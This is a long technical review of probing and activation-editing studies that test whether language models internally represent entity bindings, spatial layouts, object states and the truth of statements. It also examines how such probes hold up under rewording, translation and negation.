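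No probe guided this edit, and nobody selected it for its effect on the output, so it avoids the subspace illusion. But the test has the same weakness as the deletion of chess pieces. A continuation failed if it described draining, pouring or mixing a beaker that should be empty, so an edit that only made the model less likely to mention the beaker would pass. A more informative test would change the amount from four units to two and check that the model never describes draining more than two.

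*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the result tentative evidence for an approximate representation of the state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that results from a test based on models' predictions conflict with such probe results, and suggests that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it. The probes were also trained and scored on the same kind of text, so it is unclear whether they would work on text worded differently.

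### Building propositions from words

The main test in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) is a change of wording. Each text names two people and gives each one's country, occupation and favourite food. The probes had to recover all six facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

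There are too many possible facts to train a probe for each, so the method assembles each fact from parts, starting with separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. The direction for "Italy" is the average activation for Italy minus the average over all countries. At each token, the country probe picks the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or reports no country if every product falls below a threshold.

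These probes can find Carol, Samuel, Italy and Japan in a text but cannot tell who lives where. For that, the method relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the word and a part that links it to other words. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru, then

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f_A(\text{Laos}) + b_A(0)$$

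while Bob and Peru carry $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. Exchanging $b_E(0)$ and $b_E(1)$ makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Peru.

To find the subspace that contains these binding vectors, Feng and colleagues first erased the link. They moved the binding vectors of both names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess between Laos and Peru. They then added a small vector $x$ to Alice and subtracted it from Bob, and added $y$ to Laos and subtracted it from Peru. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right answer when they ask where each person lives. Changing only the names leaves $F$ at about 0.5, because the countries remain interchangeable. $F$ rises only when $x$ and $y$ match, and the mixed second derivative

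$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

measures which directions match. They kept the 50 most important directions of $H$, out of 5,120. If $U$ holds those directions and $S$ their strengths, the binding similarity of two activations is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top\, U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

The last step assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with which it has the highest similarity.

### From templates to stories and Spanish

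Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on templates such as "Carol lives in Italy." Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrote the test texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. In Carol's story, that sentence becomes a description of a countryside with apple orchards. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The overlap score is the number of facts that are both predicted and true, divided by the number that are predicted or true.

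| Method and measure | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model: all six facts right | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Probes: all six facts right | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Asking the model: overlap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Probes: overlap | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probes with a random binding subspace: overlap | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row is the most useful baseline. Feng and colleagues note that random guessing would score near zero, but a method that finds every word and assigns all the facts to one person gets three right and three wrong. Nine different facts are then predicted or true, and three are both, so the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. The probes achieve about 85% of the possible improvement over the random-subspace scores in stories and 69% in Spanish.

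Many of the errors come from finding words rather than linking them. In stories, the separate probes found the right names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of texts, so even perfect linking would leave the score well below 1. In Spanish, the food probe was right in only 58% of texts.

Transfer of this kind rules out explanations that depend on the template. A probe that relied on a fixed position in the sentence, the phrase "lives in" or the full stop after a country would fail in a story. Memorised combinations can't explain the results either, because the researchers paired the people and attributes at random.

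Success across templates, stories and translations doesn't rule out reliance on shared content words. The story still contains "Carol" and "Italy", and the Spanish version has "Carol" and "Italia". Recognising a country in both languages requires word meanings that carry over between them, but not a model of the situation. The links between people and attributes are therefore the part of the result that matters for a world model. Probes for true and false statements face a harder test, since a statement and its negation can share nearly all their words.

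Assigning each attribute to the last person named could also produce many of those links. This rule would be perfect on the templates, and it would often work in a story that introduces one person and then the other. Feng and colleagues did not report its score, which would be a better baseline than a random subspace. They found that their subspace partly tracks the relative order of names and attributes. As a check, they plotted the similarities for a sentence in which Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively. The rule would assign both countries to Laura, but the similarities grouped Greg with Peru and Laura with Italy. This counts against the rule, though it is only one example in simple wording.

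### Exchanging the links

To test whether the model uses the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts about three people and swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in the subspace, at every layer. If the text puts Alice in Laos and Bob in Peru, the model should place Alice in Peru and Bob in Laos after the swap, and the third person's country should not change. They asked about all three people in 200 versions of the text and counted only the lowest of the three accuracies, which makes the test selective as well as causal.

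A subspace of fifty dimensions was enough to make the exchanges work. It came from texts about two people but also worked for exchanges involving a third, which is a good sign that it belongs to the model's general way of linking words and isn't fitted to a pair of positions. Random subspaces of every size failed. Distributed alignment search, also trained on two-person texts, found subspaces that could exchange the first two people but not the second and third. Reading the links is less reliable than editing them, however, because the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second and third people.

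The exchanges used only template texts, so the evidence that the model uses the links is limited to those texts. The evidence that the links survive a change of genre comes from probes. Repeating the exchange inside the stories would test whether the model uses the links there too.

Feng and colleagues also studied cases where the model answers wrongly. When they put "Always answer the opposite" before a template text, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly in 7% of texts, while the probes recovered all six in 98%. After they fine-tuned the model to answer Spanish questions wrongly, its answers had an overlap score of 0, compared with 0.68 for the probes. They conclude that the model often represents the text faithfully even when its answers are unfaithful. The results also show that the probes aren't just reading the answer the model is about to give. When a text contradicted gender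 stereotypes about occupations, the probes did worse too, though by less than the model's answers, so some of the bias probably affects how the model links the words.

### Directions between objects

Linking a person to a country only requires matching the two, but a layout of objects also has geometry, since "left" should be the opposite of "right" and successive steps should add up. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this geometry in Llama-3.2-3B with probes trained on synthetic descriptions of object positions. They also edited the activations to test whether the geometry affects the model's output.

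Even a successful edit of this kind may only make the model more likely to produce the word "right", because a direction that separates "right" from other relations may mainly represent the word. If the edit changed the model's representation of the layout, the model should also answer "left" when asked about the other object.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, combined a similar geometry with a change of wording. Their probe applies a linear map $B$ to the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two objects and uses the difference

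$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should increase with the number of steps between the objects, and its direction should show the type of relation, such as "left of" or "above". The researchers described small grids, ordered variables, social interactions, family trees and metro maps, with the sentences in random order. They then appended a list of the objects and read the activations there, so that the distance between two words in the description could not reveal how the objects were related.

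In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation with the true distances was about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types was between 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks scored close to 0. Some structures can't fit this code because vectors give the same sum in any order. The probe would have to put a mother's father and a father's mother in the same place.

The score for distances is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions mention every pair of neighbours and no other pairs. Suppose five objects stand in a row and a predictor uses only which of them appear together in a sentence. It gives each such pair a distance of 1 and all other pairs the same larger distance. Its rank correlation with the true distances is 0.89, higher than the probe's. Comparing the probe with an untrained network doesn't rule out this explanation, because the untrained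 network may not carry information about shared sentences to the list of objects in usable form. The relation types are better evidence, since sharing a sentence doesn't show which object is on the left. But for family trees, the probe did well on relation types in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender.

Diego-Simón and colleagues then changed the wording. Replacing "to the right of" with "rightward of", and the other relation terms with similar variants, lowered the scores modestly. New object names lowered them much more, which suggests that the probe relies partly on the 13 names used in training. For grids, they also took probes trained on the controlled sentences and tested them on more natural descriptions in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The scores stayed well above chance and above those of an untrained network. Because the relation words changed, the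 probes could not have relied on a single English phrase, but they might have detected meanings shared across languages, such as "left".

For the edit, they converted the direction for a relation back into the model's activation space and added it to the activation of the correct answer. In the middle layers, this raised the probability of a correct answer, and subtracting the direction lowered it. As with the edits to cities' locations, the increase is more informative than the decrease, but the evidence would be stronger if adding the direction to a wrong object made the model choose that object. Errors in the relation types also correlated with worse answers to questions about the structure, whereas errors in the distances did not. That fits the suspicion that the distances partly reflect which objects were mentioned together.

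### States that the task doesn't need

A model may keep only part of a situation. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) give the example of a text about objects in boxes. A reader can answer questions about how many objects each box contains by remembering only the counts. The reader also has to know where the key is to predict what happens when someone moves it to box C.

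They describe this with functions $\phi$ that merge states of the world. The coarsest one that still allows perfect action only has to satisfy

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the best next action in state $s$. A finer one preserves the long-term value of every action, and a finer one still preserves everything required to predict future states. In their task, the model has to rearrange objects in a row of containers by moving left or right, picking things up and putting them down. If the next step is to pick up a letter from the nearest basket, the coarsest description contains only "letter" and "here", whereas the finest also includes the location of the crown at the far end.

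With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B completed 3% of the tasks in the simpler version, and Mistral 2%. After fine-tuning, they completed 88% and 92%. Li, Cao and Cheung then probed the vector of the last token, from which the model predicts its next word. In the fine-tuned models, they could read the next object and its location from this vector, but little about where all the objects were. They conclude that the models mainly encode what the task requires, rather than a general account of the world.

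The conclusion holds for the last token but not necessarily for the whole network. When the researchers probed the vectors of the objects' names in the fine-tuned Llama model, they recovered over 95% of the information about the objects' current containers, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Some of that information may come from the initial layout, because a word's vector in a Llama model can't reflect anything that comes after the word, and a few moves leave most objects where they were. Still, a transformer can store each fact at its own token and use attention to retrieve it when needed.

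Differences in which tokens were probed help to reconcile the findings on larger models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between seven boxes, and found that the last token of Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode the contents of all seven. Li, Nye and Andreas decoded states from the tokens for the beakers, objects and people involved, as did Feng and colleagues. A failed probe at the last token is therefore weak evidence that a model has no representation of the situation, though it does count against a single, complete summary.

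Li, Cao and Cheung apply the same reasoning to Othello. They argue that most of the board follows from the list of legal moves, so a network trained to predict legal moves would need information about the board anyway. But the list does not determine every square, and probes decode nearly all squares.

### Representations that a model forms and does not use

Even when activations mirror a situation, the model may be unable to apply them to a new question. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call such a representation inert. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long random walk as a list of words, such as "city" followed by a neighbouring word. Earlier research had found that the activations for the words come to resemble the grid. One measure of this is

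$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbouring squares and 0 otherwise. The measure falls as neighbours become more alike relative to other pairs.

Lepori and colleagues repeated this finding in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, then asked the models for the next word of the walk. The models reliably continued with a neighbouring word when the walk formed the start of their own reply, but often failed when it was part of the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens before the answer. The activations during the walk resembled the grid equally well in both cases.

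A second task required the models to use the grid in a new way. After the walk, they saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40%, and choosing any observed neighbour gives 33% for rules that move one square. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The arrangement of the words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models had not carried the layout over.

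The resemblance may be weaker evidence of a map than it seems. In a random walk, every word follows one of its neighbours. If attention mixed each word's activation with that of the word before it, neighbours would become more alike and $E$ would fall, even if the model had never worked out a layout. This mixing would help the model continue the walk, but it wouldn't help it find a word two squares below another. Lepori and colleagues made no edits, so their experiments can't distinguish an unused map from a record of which words occurred together.

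They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt included the coordinates. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores don't show what current systems can do.

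## True and false statements in changed wording

Statements about any subject can be true or false, whereas a game board or a map covers a single domain. A general representation of truth should therefore represent both "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" as false, even though they differ in subject and wording. It should also distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France", which differ by only one word. This negation test is harder than the tests applied to the propositional probes.

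In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason why a network trained to predict text might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later it began to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which lowered its prediction error.

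### Why early probes failed on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and the probes achieved high accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. Adding negated statements to a set of common facts lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

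A simple model shows how a good probe can fail like this. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $a$ be $+1$ if the city and country it names belong together and $-1$ if they don't. The two agree in affirmative statements and are opposite in negated ones. If the activations contain both, a linear probe with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ returns

$$\alpha t + \beta a = \begin{cases} (\alpha + \beta)\,t & \text{affirmative} \\ (\alpha - \beta)\,t & \text{negated} \end{cases}$$

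Training on affirmative statements constrains only the sum of the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the probe can classify every affirmative statement correctly and still misclassify every negated one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such a reversal in some layers and not in others. It measured probes by AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in the middle layers. A researcher who chose an early layer because the probe worked on affirmative facts there would have ended up with a probe that tended to score false negated statements above true ones.

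### Transfer between subjects

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to separate truth from features that correlate with it, and used them to test Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The basic datasets each follow a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "[number] is larger than [number]". Other datasets negate the statements about cities and translations, replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also used three datasets from other researchers, which contain more varied statements.

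Negation also helps to separate truth from probability. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of a translation statement correlates at 0.95 with the probability the model assigns to the text. For negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". As a further check, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset of non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

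In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might represent truth. They gave it a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true or false, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto". The replacements changed the model's answer most at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. They used activations from the end of the statement for their probes. Their preferred probe uses the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

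Wording alone could still explain some of the results. Garg trained predictors on the words and letter sequences of the statements, without a language model. When trained and tested on the same dataset, these predictors scored near chance for most subjects but reached 0.99 for "larger" comparisons and 0.97 for "smaller" ones. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is a better test. The table compares the accuracy of the published probes on such transfers with that of a text-only predictor trained and tested on the same datasets.

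| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" comparisons | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger" comparisons | "Smaller" comparisons | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Probes trained on number comparisons recover 94% of the headroom on Spanish translations, even though nothing in the wording of the comparisons helps with the translations. The transfer to negated translations also suggests that the model itself does at least part of the combining of facts with negation. If its activations held only the association $a$ and, separately, whether the statement was negated, a probe would have to multiply the two to get the truth. A linear probe can't compute a product, which is also why linear probes failed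 to read black and white discs in Othello.

Negation, one part of that combination, seems to be largely independent of language. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took a negation direction from English and applied it to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian in three models. Adding the direction introduced a negation at least 85.6% of the time, and subtracting it removed one at least 88.0% of the time. These edits concern negation, not whether the resulting statement is true.

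In the table, the text-only predictor gets every "smaller" comparison wrong because it has learned to recognise when the first number is larger, which makes these statements false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe gets almost all of them wrong too, so it had probably found the order of the numbers rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models have more abstract representations of truth. The number comparisons fit this conclusion, but on negated statements about cities the probe does worse in the largest model.

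### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed them two labelled translation statements and asked them to label a third as TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. They then added it to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Let $D$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, the effect of the edit is

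$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

so 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. The formula for true statements exchanges the two labels.

| Direction from | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
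| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" comparisons | difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

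A direction found using only statements about cities can change how a model labels Spanish vocabulary. This experiment combines an intervention with a test of transfer, which few of the edits to cities' locations did. The table also shows that a direction's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Logistic regression and the difference of averages classified the translations about equally well, but edits with their directions had very different effects in the smaller model.

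The last row is a problem for the claim about truth. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text, with no factual statements involved, had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements in both models. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability nearly coincide in this test set. They found a clearer difference when pushing true statements towards FALSE, where the probability direction had an effect of only 0.27 in the largest model, compared with 0.95 for the truth direction. Repeating the edits on negated translations would help to separate truth from probability. Adding a truth direction should still push a false statement towards TRUE, whereas adding a probability direction should have little effect or the opposite one.

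### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether such a representation is enough like a belief to be called one.

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- **Coherence:** the values fit together logically. If the model represents a statement as true, it should represent its negation as false, and it should also have a value for combinations such as "A and B". Rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change its value.
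- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the representation works for every subject, whether cities, numbers or job applicants. If truth lies along one direction for all subjects but points the opposite way for some, the representation fails.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to decide what to write, in the way one would expect of a belief.

Uniformity requires invariance across subjects, and part of coherence requires it across wording. Uniformity also matters in practice, because if a probe works only on the subjects in its training data, no one can use it to find out what a model believes about questions whose answers people don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein take the misaligned directions for statements about cities and their negations as weak evidence against uniformity, but they allow that better probing methods might find a uniform pattern that a single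 direction misses.

No single standard is enough. "True and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" match truth on almost any dataset with settled answers, so a probe for either property would look like an accurate probe for truth. Such properties can also be coherent. Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's *information* and *use*. Use is harder to test for a belief than for grammatical number, because the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal.

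In their example, the model chooses whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model might choose the newspaper. The edits by Marks and Tegmark don't meet this standard, because they only change a label that the model is explicitly prompted to give.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited models as the models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions. They found a direction separating correct from incorrect answers and added or subtracted it as Qwen2-7B wrote. The error rate ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, a difference of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. A random direction changed the error rate by less than one point. The direction they found therefore affects open-ended answers,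 but most of the errors remain.

### How rewording weakens the separation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested coherence under rewording in ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three question-answering datasets: MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They changed the text by

- making one to five random typing errors
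- inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- adding a negation, which also reverses the correct label
- rearranging the sentence into the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*
- machine-translating it into French or Spanish.

They measured distance from familiar text by perplexity. For a statement with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

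A perplexity of 10 means the text is about as hard for the model to predict as a series of choices between ten equally likely tokens. The OLMo training data are public, so Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against them. Across the different versions of the true and false statements, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with a measure of how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in the data.

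The researchers trained new linear and nonlinear probes on each version of the text, so poor results can't be due to testing a probe on wording it wasn't trained on. They also used P(True), which doesn't involve a probe. It gives the model six examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers.

All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original true and false statements in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues summarise this decline with the slope of a fitted line. They call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so the values are useful mainly for comparison.

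| Model | True/false statements, nonlinear probe | True/false statements, P(True) | MMLU, nonlinear probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

Most models separated true from false statements less well on every dataset, which is substantial evidence that truth becomes harder to read from unusual text. The decline on MMLU was about as steep for questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had answered correctly in their original form, so the decline isn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

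The differences between models are less reliable. A slope depends on both how much AUC falls and how much the changes raise the model's perplexity. If AUC dropped by 0.1 in two models, but perplexity rose by 50 in one and by 20 in the other, the second slope would be two and a half times as steep. A model that predicts text well could look brittle simply because its perplexity rises less.

The steep slopes for the largest Llama model may also reflect the choice of layers. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last, and the last. In a model with 80 layers, this leaves out most of the middle, where Cho and colleagues' probes usually worked best in other models. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer using the original text and kept it for the changed versions. P(True), which doesn't depend on a layer, declined much less in this model.

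Perplexity doesn't explain every drop in AUC either. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but relative to that rise it lowered AUC more than the other changes did. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUC of the retrained probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes, not from the models' representations.

### Paraphrases that keep the answer intact

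Cho and colleagues report a much more stable result. They trained a probe on Qwen2-7B's activations for original TruthfulQA answers, then tested it on paraphrased answers to other questions. The AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.998 on the training data.

Their paraphrases, however, only put a fixed phrase ("The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," or "Simply put,") before an otherwise unchanged answer. The probe reads the last token, which the added phrase doesn't change. The test rules out a probe that depends on how an answer begins, but it gives little evidence about how a probe handles new vocabulary or sentence structure.

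The questions changed along with the wording, so the drop from 0.998 doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Probes for the same model scored between about 0.91 and 0.94 on original answers to unseen questions, so the introductory phrases apparently made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict Haller and colleagues, who tested their probes on damaged spelling, altered word order and other languages. Cho and colleagues only added a few words before the same answer.

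### What a failed transfer can mean

When a probe trained on one kind of text fails on another, it may have learned a poor direction, such as one that mixes truth with association. The model may also represent truth differently in the new text. Or it may not have understood the new text well enough to tell whether it is true. Further tests can help to distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | New probe trained on the new text | Probe trained on several other kinds of text | Model's own answers about the new text |
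|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a poor direction | works | works | mostly right |
| The representation changed | works | fails | mostly right |
| The model did not understand the text | fails | fails | mostly wrong |

The negation failures fit the first row. New probes work on negated statements, and training on statements about cities together with their negations produces a direction that also works on negated statements about translations.

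Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern across question-answering datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training the probes on several datasets and testing them on one left out raised the average from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average stayed at 0.50. The narrow training data therefore caused much of the failure in the larger models.

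The test dataset needs to be left out of the probe's training because the probe could otherwise succeed by adding up a separate truth direction for each subject, much as it can build a world map out of country labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on data about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not generalise to five other types of truth, but that a probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. It concludes that directions general to these domains exist. One vector can read them all, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses a common format.

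In the same study, the probe directions for sycophancy and the other types of truth were more similar in base models than in chat models, and probes transferred much better between them. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model therefore seems to change how the model represents truth, making sycophancy less similar to the other types.

A successful new probe also needs to be compared with a text-only baseline. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a TruthfulQA probe scored below chance on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, but new probes scored up to 0.99. They conclude that the same kind of signal was present but in a different direction. However, even the smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.73 on TruthfulQA. Such a weak model is unlikely to have learned nearly all the answers, so the new probes may have relied on differences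 in how the correct and hallucinated answers were written.

The losses from typing errors are closest to the last row, because new probes and P(True) both did worse. The errors may also have removed some of the information from the text, since a typing error in a date or a short name can change what a statement says. Researchers could ask the model to restore each damaged sentence and analyse only the sentences it restores correctly. If the separation recovers on those sentences, the model mainly had trouble reading the damaged text. If it stays low, the model can work out what the sentence says but still doesn't represent its truth in a form the probes can detect.
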